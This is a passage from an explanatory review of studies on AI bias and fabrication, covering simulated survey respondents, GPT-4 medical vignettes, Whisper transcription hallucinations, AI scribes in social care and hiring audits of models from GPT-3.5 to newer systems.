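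The paper also reports that the models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. This claim is weaker, because it rests on counting words from a list of known stereotypes. The list includes "tall" and "athletic" as stereotypes of Black people, and GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more of the words listed for Black people than its descriptions of Black people did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a poor measure, which is why they developed their own.

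### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies now sell simulated people for market research, and some social scientists have proposed using them in place of human participants. Flattering clichés matter more in these uses because clients and researchers want to know what real people think.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. The models answered open questions from the perspective of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, with 100 answers per group. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group and what the respondent thinks about immigration.

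Wang and colleagues asked some people to answer as themselves and others to answer as they imagined a member of another group would. They then measured which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more. On the question about what life is like, they used six measures of similarity for each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per group.

The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might well imagine such an answer, but a blind person would probably talk about immigration without bringing up their sight.

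Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People seldom state their race or disability when they write, so text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders. If so, a name should work better than a label, because people's names are attached to their own writing. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black respondents, though it didn't close the gap.

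The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group, model and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only about three of them across 100 answers. Raising the temperature didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

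This flattening may be worse for some groups. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), the same study under another title, cites research in which seeing a group as varied led to less prejudice and discrimination.

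Flattened answers can mislead a client badly when the model also exaggerates the difference between groups, as in the stereotype hallucinations about inkblots. Suppose a bank wants to know who would use a new app, and surveys 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people. The simulated version might look like this:

| Survey | Older people who would use it | Younger people who would use it |
|---|---|---|
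| Real people | 55% (± 3.1 points) | 70% (± 2.8 points) |
| Simulated people | 10% (± 1.9 points) | 95% (± 1.4 points) |

The bank would give up on older customers, even though most of them wanted the app. It could not detect the mistake from the margins of error, which are smaller in the simulated survey because the answers vary less. The worse survey therefore looks more precise. Adding more simulated people would narrow the margins further without correcting the figures.

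In public policy, the outsider's perspective may be the bigger problem. Wang and colleagues note that medical treatments favoured by carers and relatives have often taken priority over the accommodations and reduced stigma that autistic people prefer. A health department that consulted simulated autistic people might mostly get the views of carers and relatives.

Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal on annotation tasks such as judging whether a message is toxic, and they consider simulated respondents easier to justify in a pilot study than as a replacement for people. A company that only wants a wide range of reactions to a product can give the simulated respondents invented hobbies and habits, which usually produced more variety than race or gender did.

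The four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict likely text, but newer models may have improved. The study tested open-ended answers from individuals, so it doesn't contradict work in which models reproduced an experiment's average result.

### Patients for teaching

Medical teachers use short descriptions of patients, called vignettes, to train students to recognise diseases. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 vignettes for each of 18 conditions, using ten prompts 100 times each. In each prompt, they gave the diagnosis and asked for the patient's demographic details.

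GPT-4 took real differences between groups and made them enormous. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people and in women, 97% of its patients were Black, 84% were female and 81% were Black women. One way to judge such figures is to work out how large the real difference in risk would have to be for them to be accurate:

implied relative risk = (group's share of cases ÷ everyone else's) ÷ (group's share of population ÷ everyone else's)

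Of the 1,000 invented sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, compared with about 13.5% of Americans. If real patients had the same racial makeup, Black Americans would be about 180 times as likely as other Americans to have sarcoidosis, calculated as (96.6 ÷ 3.4) ÷ (13.5 ÷ 86.5).

| Disease | Group | Share of GPT-4's patients | Implied risk compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Black people | 97% | 180 times |
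| Rheumatoid arthritis | Women | 97% | 38 times |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 96% | 22 times |

GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease, and it also created differences where there are hardly any. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect the sexes about equally, but most of the patients it invented with these diseases were men. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* similarly reports that men were 90% of GPT-4's invented heart failure patients and 88% of those with high blood pressure, compared with about 50% and 49% of real patients.

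Asian and Hispanic patients generally appeared too rarely in Zack and colleagues' vignettes, but too often in those about hepatitis B and tuberculosis. When told to avoid bias, GPT-4 wrote about more women and more Black patients for every disease, regardless of who gets it. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group changed little.

GPT-4's repetition may be defensible for some diseases, because each prompt requested one patient rather than a representative sample. A teacher who wants one patient with sarcoidosis may want a typical one. If the most typical patient is a Black woman, then describing a Black woman is a sensible answer to each prompt, even though the thousand answers together are badly unrepresentative. This defence doesn't work for heart failure, where men and women are about equally typical. It also doesn't help a teacher who builds a course one vignette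 at a time, because the vignettes together would still be unrepresentative.

### Diagnosis and treatment advice

Zack and colleagues separately tested GPT-4 on giving advice about patients rather than inventing them. They took 19 teaching cases written by experts, changed only the patient's race and gender, and ran each version 25 times. The changes significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 19.

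In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this diagnosis first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the others.

In another case, the patient's breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, and GPT-4 put the clot first on its list of possible diagnoses for almost every patient. It ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men, which looks like a familiar form of sexism, but the difference was only between about eighth and ninth place.

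Across all 19 cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging such as a CT scan 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a heart case that another team had used to test cardiologists, it rated a stress test highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women.

Some differences did not follow the usual stereotype. GPT-4 was most inclined to agree that a patient was exaggerating pain when the patient was a White man, and least inclined when the patient was a Black woman. No group consistently received worse diagnoses, so pooling all the cases could have hidden large differences in individual cases.

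These tests involved no invented patients, and GPT-4 was given the facts of each case. They show that the same model had both problems, but not that one causes the other.

A more recent test of advice is harder to interpret. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders compared models' answers to pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity. They judged that 91% of the answers should have been the same, but most differed in content. Models often give different answers when the same question is repeated, so this result means little without a comparison with answers to repeated questions.

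### Invented patients in later models

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the vignette test with the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 36,000 vignettes for the same 18 conditions and subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share in the vignettes.

| Model | Median excess of Black patients | Conditions off by more than 20 points for some race | Conditions off by more than 20 points for gender |
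|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Reasoning didn't help, and it may have made things worse. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of the vignettes and found that the model mentioned a disease was more common in some group, then chose a patient from that group without using any numbers. Twenty vignettes is a small sample, and the comparison with GPT-4 is approximate because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study rather than a new run.

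The heart disease study found some improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o did so for 73% of conditions, by an average of 19 points, but it produced too many women for the rest.

The skew also differs by country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that they overrepresented patients who were male, Han Chinese, well educated and well paid. Men made up 79.2% of one model's patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42.4% in national data. For *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, a study in Britain, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models for 250 patients each, without specifying a disease. Neither model produced any very young or very old people, although these are among the patients doctors see most.

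All these models are at least a year and a half old. The more recent results from *StereoTales* suggest that newer models still stereotype the people they invent, but they don't show whether the medical errors are still this large.

### When a stereotyped fiction matters

A single bedtime story about a male bear does no measurable harm. Fiction doesn't have to reflect the makeup of the population, and a parent who wants a female bear can ask for one. Even a story in which John tutors Maria is unobjectionable by itself, since some women named Maria do need a tutor.

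If 30 pupils in a class had each asked the 2023 models for a story about a star student helping a struggling one, about five stories would have had Maria as the struggling student and probably none would have had her as the star. Shieh and colleagues argue that such portrayals can affect children's confidence and performance. They cite psychological experiments in support but didn't test any readers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

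Teaching cases are more worrying because students are supposed to use them to learn who gets a disease. If each sarcoidosis patient has a 96.6% chance of being Black, a student who reads 20 of the vignettes has an even chance of seeing only Black patients. A student who trusted GPT-4's heart failure vignettes would think that women make up a tenth of cases, when they make up half. Docking and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether such vignettes affect clinical decisions. Students also learn from textbooks and real patients, which should correct some of the error.

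Developers sometimes train medical software on records of invented patients, partly because real records are private. Stereotypes in the invented records may go uncorrected. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that seven open language models skewed the sex of patients for most of the 20 diseases tested.

Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic program on synthetic heart failure patients, 90% of them men, and a healthy group that is half men and half women. If the program treats sex as one more piece of evidence, being male multiplies the odds of heart failure by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and being female multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. The odds for a man are then nine times those for a woman with identical symptoms. If the program gives the man a 50% chance of heart failure, it gives the woman 10%. The developer could prevent this by weighting the records to match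 real figures, but would first have to notice that the proportions were wrong.

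## Details added to records of real people

Hospitals and local councils now use AI tools to write records about real people. The tools transcribe conversations, turn transcripts into case notes and shorten long files. Anything a model adds in these tasks is something it made up without being asked to.

A model can distort a record by adding a false detail, leaving out a true one or changing the tone. Suppose a social worker's notes state that a woman has fallen twice and can't wash without help. A summary might add that she has dementia, leave out the falls, or make the same facts sound less serious by praising her for coping well "despite her limitations". Only the dementia is a fabrication, but any of these changes could affect how much help she gets.

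The clearest evidence that models treat groups differently in records of real people is in what they leave out and the tone they use. Speech recognition systems also invent text, and have done so more often for people with a speech impairment, but the main study of this problem doesn't show that the inventions follow racial or gender stereotypes.

### Invented sentences in transcripts

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, writes things that nobody said. They ran 13,140 short clips through it in April and May 2023. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group who don't.

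The researchers ran each clip twice, because invented text tends to change between runs while the correct part stays much the same. In one clip a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of this right both times, then added an instruction about softened butter in one run and an egg wash in the other. The researchers checked the suspicious clips by hand. They would have missed any invention that was identical in both runs, so their count is a minimum.

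They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Many of these clips went wrong in both runs, which gave 312 faulty transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of them harmful in at least one of these ways:

| Kind of harm | Share of faulty transcripts | Example of invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A boy with an umbrella "killed a number of people" |
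| False names, relationships or health problems | 13% | "That's my daughter", added to a story about a cat |
| False authority | 8% | "Thank you for watching!", added to *Cinderella* |

Harmful inventions therefore appeared in roughly one transcript in 220. The risk is higher for records with many sentences. If the same rate applied independently to each of 200 sentences in an interview, the chance of at least one harmful invention would be about 60%. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate may differ between short clips and continuous recordings.

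Some of the invented details involved social groups. When one speaker talked about being scared of traffic, Whisper added a remark about homeless men. In another recording, described in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added "um, which were Black".

A false racial description in a witness statement could do damage. But a few examples don't show that Whisper adds "Black" more often than "white", or adds it mainly to stories about crime. To test for a stereotype, researchers would have to count the invented descriptions and compare their contexts. They can't use the 19% figure for this because it combines stereotypes with violence and sexual content.

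The usual measure of transcription quality barely registers such errors. It is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ number of words spoken

Inserting "which were Black" into the transcript of a 1,000-word interview raises the word error rate by 0.3 percentage points, as much as mistakenly repeating "the" three times would.

### Which speakers get invented text

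Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group (p = 0.019). When Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, gender, race, education and other characteristics, the gap was slightly wider, with rates of 1.8% and 1.1%.

They attribute this to people with aphasia pausing more. On average, 41% of the length of their clips had no detectable voice or only a very weak one, compared with 15% for the control group. During a pause, the model's only input is background noise, so it may fill in plausible text, much as ChatGPT did when it had no information about Kelly.

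Pauses probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of an invention by:

e^(coefficient × difference between the groups)

The coefficient for the share of silence was 0.951, so a difference of 26 percentage points multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.28. The odds also rose with the length of the utterance, with a coefficient of 0.056 per word. People with aphasia spoke about four fewer words per clip, which multiplies their odds by about 0.80. These two effects almost cancel out, so most of the gap is associated with aphasia itself, whose coefficient was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Something else about aphasic speech may be causing the inventions.

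The study found no significant difference by race, but only 27 of the speakers were African American, so it had little chance of detecting one. The 95% confidence interval for their odds relative to those of white speakers runs from about a third to more than double.

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on a larger group of AphasiaBank speakers. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text, all by Whisper, 53 of them in clips from people with aphasia. That is about 1.2% of those speakers' clips and 0.2% of the control group's, a much wider gap than in the earlier study. The team reviewed only some of the transcripts by hand, so both rates are minimums. When they edited a set of clips, for example by adding seconds of silence, Whisper invented text in 85 clips from people with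 aphasia and 65 from the control group.

In all six services in this audit, word error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for people without it. They were also about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after controlling for aphasia, education, background noise and other factors. Most of these errors were misheard or missing words rather than invented sentences.

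Leaving words out of a transcript isn't always a fault. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how they would like a service to transcribe a hesitant sentence. All six chose the version without fillers, false starts and repetitions, because it best matched what they had meant. But a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need every repetition.

### Speech systems since 2023

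Whisper improved soon after the first study. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that had produced inventions, and only 12 still did. The fall is too large to be due to chance, since about five in six of the earlier runs on those clips had produced inventions. The researchers attribute it to an update in late November. Mei and colleagues published in 2026 but collected their transcripts in October 2023, so their results describe Whisper before this update.

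More recent tests mostly use audio with no speech in it, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips. Adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran cut that rate to 27.33%. The large difference between the first two rates suggests that the choice of noises matters a great deal. Neither is comparable with the 1.4% for clips of people talking.

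Newer speech recognition systems besides OpenAI's Whisper also output invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of noise clips, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they found no invented text in the output of five competing companies' services on the same 187 clips. However, that test favoured the competitors, because the researchers had selected clips on which Whisper failed.

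Whisper's faults may also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper is still widely used and that developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts.

Tests on noise can't show whether current systems invent more for some speakers, because the clips contain no speech. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and people speaking a second language could be at greater risk because they may pause more. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

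### From transcript to case note

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but Fortune reports that hospitals used it to transcribe appointments. Nabla, a medical tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits, according to reporting cited by Mei and colleagues.

Medical tools of this kind, often called ambient scribes, can also draft the clinical note, using a language model to select what to include from the appointment. The speech system can invent a sentence in the transcript, and the language model can then omit, soften or add to what the transcript contains when it writes the note.

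In CELCIS's 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, describes his council's tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist". Scholars argue on a Durham University page that an AI medical scribe is more like another clinician in the room, who selects material and brings assumptions to it. The second comparison seems closer for any tool that drafts notes, because a typist doesn't choose which symptoms to leave out. However, the scholars are making an argument and don't measure whether what a scribe includes or omits differs by race or gender.

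In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, conducted 39 interviews about the use of AI scribes in social work, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The tools have spread quickly, and Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that 85 local authorities were using one by early 2025.

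Most interviewees said the tools saved time. Some halved the hours they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes. Several said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them because they no longer had to take notes.

Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* gives an example of a tool inventing suicidal thoughts. In a social work file, a detail like that could affect decisions about risk for years. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, lists other problems from the Institute's report, including mistakes with accents and dialects, and wording more clinical than the conversation.

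These interviews show that errors happen, but not how often or to whom. In the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, called the reports of bias and hallucination "anecdotes". The invented suicidal thoughts could have appeared in anyone's file. Mistakes with accents would probably affect some groups more than others, but nobody in this study compared transcripts for speakers with different accents.

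Handwritten notes have gaps too. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers who visited older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but a fair audit would still compare AI-written notes with the notes social workers would otherwise have written.

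### Men's and women's care records

Researchers can make a controlled comparison when they already have the text that a model is supposed to summarise. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London local authority, each a social worker's description of an older person's needs in 200 to 500 words.

Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each record for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and everything else stayed the same. He excluded records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

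The standard he applied is called counterfactual fairness. In simplified form, and ignoring words such as "he" and "she", it requires that:

P(summary | record about a woman) = P(summary | same record about a man)

A difference within one pair may be random, just as a difference between one letter for Kelly and one for Joseph may be. Rickman therefore looked for differences across all the pairs, using word counts and two classifiers that score how positive a text sounds.

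Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma, a Google model of similar size, showed several. These are word counts from Gemma's summaries, 3,702 for each gender:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
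| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries for men used slightly more physical health terms overall, about one extra word in every five or six summaries. Some pairs differed much more. In one, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's listed only "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary described an 84-year-old with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman's summary, based on the same record, described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

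The word "text" is in the table because Gemma often began women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes", while men's summaries more often began by describing the person. The summaries had a maximum length, so these openings may have left less room for diagnoses. This could explain some of the omissions, but not why the phrasing depended on gender. Rickman found no significant evidence that the gender gap in positive tone varied with the length limit, which counts slightly against this explanation.

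Gemma's summaries of men also sounded slightly more negative. That tone would hurt a man in a reference letter, but it could help him here because care services go to the people who need them most. An auditor who looked only for the group with less flattering descriptions would misidentify who was at a disadvantage.

Rickman also checked whether the extra diagnoses were real by searching the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record. He found 18 cases in 29,616 summaries, 11 for women and 7 for men. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Rickman concludes that the gender differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from leaving out information about women, not from inventing illnesses for men.

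That conclusion is convincing for diagnoses, but the search would have missed invented statements about what someone can do. In one pair, the man was "unable to access the community", while the woman was "able to manage her daily activities" despite her mobility and memory problems. If the record didn't support the claim about the woman, it was a faithfulness hallucination, but it contained none of the 54 terms in a suspicious place. The true number of fabrications could therefore be well above 18.

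The study's two newer models date from 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the best current models would perform. The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 may not hold for other tasks, since Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in the model's summaries of Wikipedia content. LSE, where Rickman works, notes that it is unclear which models councils use. Rickman didn't give the summaries to care managers, so the effect on people's care is an inference.

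### Rewriting people's own words

People also use models to polish their own writing, such as a personal statement or a complaint. The edited text may keep the facts but lose some of what was distinctive about its author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) measured this effect.

They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They then scored the complexity of each text and compared the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ from one author to another:

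reduction = 1 − (variance after rewriting ÷ variance before)

When Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, the variance in their complexity fell by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Sourati and colleagues give an overall range of 21–50% for the reduction. Of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and type of text, ten showed a significant reduction and one showed a smaller, non-significant one. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of scientific texts, complexity became more varied.

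The rewriting also changed how the author came across. The researchers trained classifiers on texts by people with known characteristics to guess an author's age, gender, politics and personality. After rewriting, the guesses became less accurate and shifted in consistent directions. The classifiers judged authors to be Democrats much more often and male slightly more often. They also more often judged authors to be older, and rated them as less empathetic.

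This changes the tone without fabricating anything, and it pushes everyone towards the same dominant style instead of giving each group its own stereotype. An edited statement by a woman might sound more like a typical man's, whereas ChatGPT's letters made women sound warmer than men. The results don't conflict, because the model was editing an author's own words in the first case and describing somebody else in the second.

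The classifiers were trained on unedited writing, so some of the shift may reflect how they handle unfamiliar polished prose. A human reader might not think the author was older or male. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that removing clues about identity could protect some people from discrimination, but warn that it could also hide language that clinicians use to recognise depression or suicidal thoughts.

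Their check that the rewriting preserved meaning is also too coarse for official records. They used embeddings to compare the overall meaning of each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. A long statement could score that high even if the model had added one false diagnosis or removed the word "not".

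## Whether models that invent stereotypes also decide by them

Models that invent weaker careers for women often do not rank women lower when they screen job applications. Hiring is the area where researchers have tested models' decisions most thoroughly. In a large audit, one old model favoured White and male applicants, but many later models slightly favoured Black and female applicants, and some showed no clear gap. The same model can also favour different groups depending on the question.

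### Why the inference fails

A name probably matters less when a model screens a résumé than when it writes one, because the model is given the applicant's career and doesn't have to invent it. Safety training may also affect the two tasks differently, since a request to accept or reject a named applicant looks like a test for discrimination and a request for a sample résumé doesn't.

GPT-4o mini gave women shorter careers than men when it wrote résumés for Guilbeault and colleagues' study. But when it screened matched applicants in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, it called back slightly more women than men.

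A model's scores alone don't determine who gets a job, because that also depends on the number of places. Suppose three men score 60, 70 and 95, and three women score 74, 75 and 76. Both groups average 75. If there is one place, a man gets it, but if there are four, three go to women. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) compared common measures of bias with the outcomes of two allocation tasks across ten models. Measures based on average gaps didn't reliably predict which models would produce unequal outcomes. The adjectives in a letter are probably an even less reliable guide to decisions than scores are.

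### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* covers models from GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, to several from 2026. The researchers took 6,006 real American entry-level job ads and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name.

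Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The temperature was zero, and reasoning models had their hidden reasoning turned off. A similar comparison of men and women used 48,048 pairs. The measure was simple:

gap = callback rate for White (or male) applicants − callback rate for Black (or female) applicants

A positive number in this table therefore favours White or male applicants. Gaps marked "n.s." were not significantly different from zero.

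| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
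| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White applicants, and the only one that favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, or seven after a correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

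Most of these gaps are small. The researchers point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with 108 large American companies. But the model called back 91% of applicants, so White applicants received only about 2% more callbacks than Black ones, compared with 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit. Its bias looks more serious in the rejections, since it turned down about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of White ones.

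The largest gap in the table, 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, favours women. Because the model called back only a quarter of applicants, that gap made women's chances about 26% better than men's. The researchers rightly count this as unequal treatment too.

They describe the overall pattern as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in safety training caused it. This is plausible, but the audit didn't test the cause, and GPT-3.5-turbo is its only model from 2023. A model's date is also only part of the explanation, because other old models already favoured women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested 120 real résumés on seven models of that period, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé.

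### Why other audits disagree

Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured women in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but favoured men in another audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). In that audit, the model had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified, for each of 332,044 Indian job advertisements. The model recommended the woman 41% of the time.

The two audits differed in country and type of job, but the forced choice probably matters. The model had only the job and the applicant's gender to go on, so a slight preference could decide almost every case. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma-2, a far wider spread than in any audit that gave models a résumé.

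Models also tended to recommend men for construction jobs and women for personal care jobs. Llama-3.1 was more likely to choose women when an advertisement mentioned flexible hours, and men when it mentioned night shifts or frequent travel.

The role assigned to a model can matter even more. Llama-3.1 chose women 11% of the time when prompted to behave like a disagreeable person and more than 95% of the time when prompted to be very open to new experiences. A percentage from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in another company's software.

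Realistic details can also produce bias that a simple test prompt would miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they used simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Where bias appeared, it always favoured Black or female applicants.

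The direction of the bias also depends on the question asked. Most of the models in Gerszberg and colleagues' study offered women less pay, although they generally rated women as more qualified and were more willing to hire them. The pay gap was small, under 3 cents per dollar across all industries. Each question was a separate request, so the decision to hire more women can't have caused the lower salary offers.

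Some models will decline to choose if the prompt allows it. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of equally qualified applicants for real job descriptions, so the sensible answer was to choose neither. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose neither 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When the models had to choose, they tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German.

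Other results conflict because studies tested different kinds of software or combined demographic groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an audit in which White names won 85% of comparisons. That audit tested systems that match résumés to jobs by comparing embeddings, rather than chatbots. The same paper cites a test of more than 360,000 résumés in which models scored Black men lower but favoured Black women. Comparing all Black applicants with all White ones would partly hide both effects.

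Studies also disagree because they signal identity in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that, across 14.8 million prompts, different signals of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A study that uses names can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model than one that states race explicitly.

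### What newer models do

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether question format explains the conflicting results. They gave job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring task, callback rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point rating scale, which could be a real but very small advantage.

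Ranking was harder to test because the models detected an obvious audit. When four identical applications carried names associated with different races, every model ranked them all equal. But the models also did this when all four names suggested the same group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so some of these ties reflect identical qualifications. The ties don't show how a model would rank the mixed applications an employer receives.

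Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the applicants' qualifications, balancing them so that no racial group had better applications overall. In hiring, the results ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. Being listed first raised an applicant by an estimated 0.11 places, a larger effect than that of race, though the difference was not significant.

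This is good evidence that newer models need not have large average gaps based on names. The evidence is weaker for loans and patients, where the ranking test could have missed larger effects. The study also used only 12 basic applications for each subject and mostly turned reasoning off. Models could still discriminate based on other signals, such as dialect.

### When the average gap is zero

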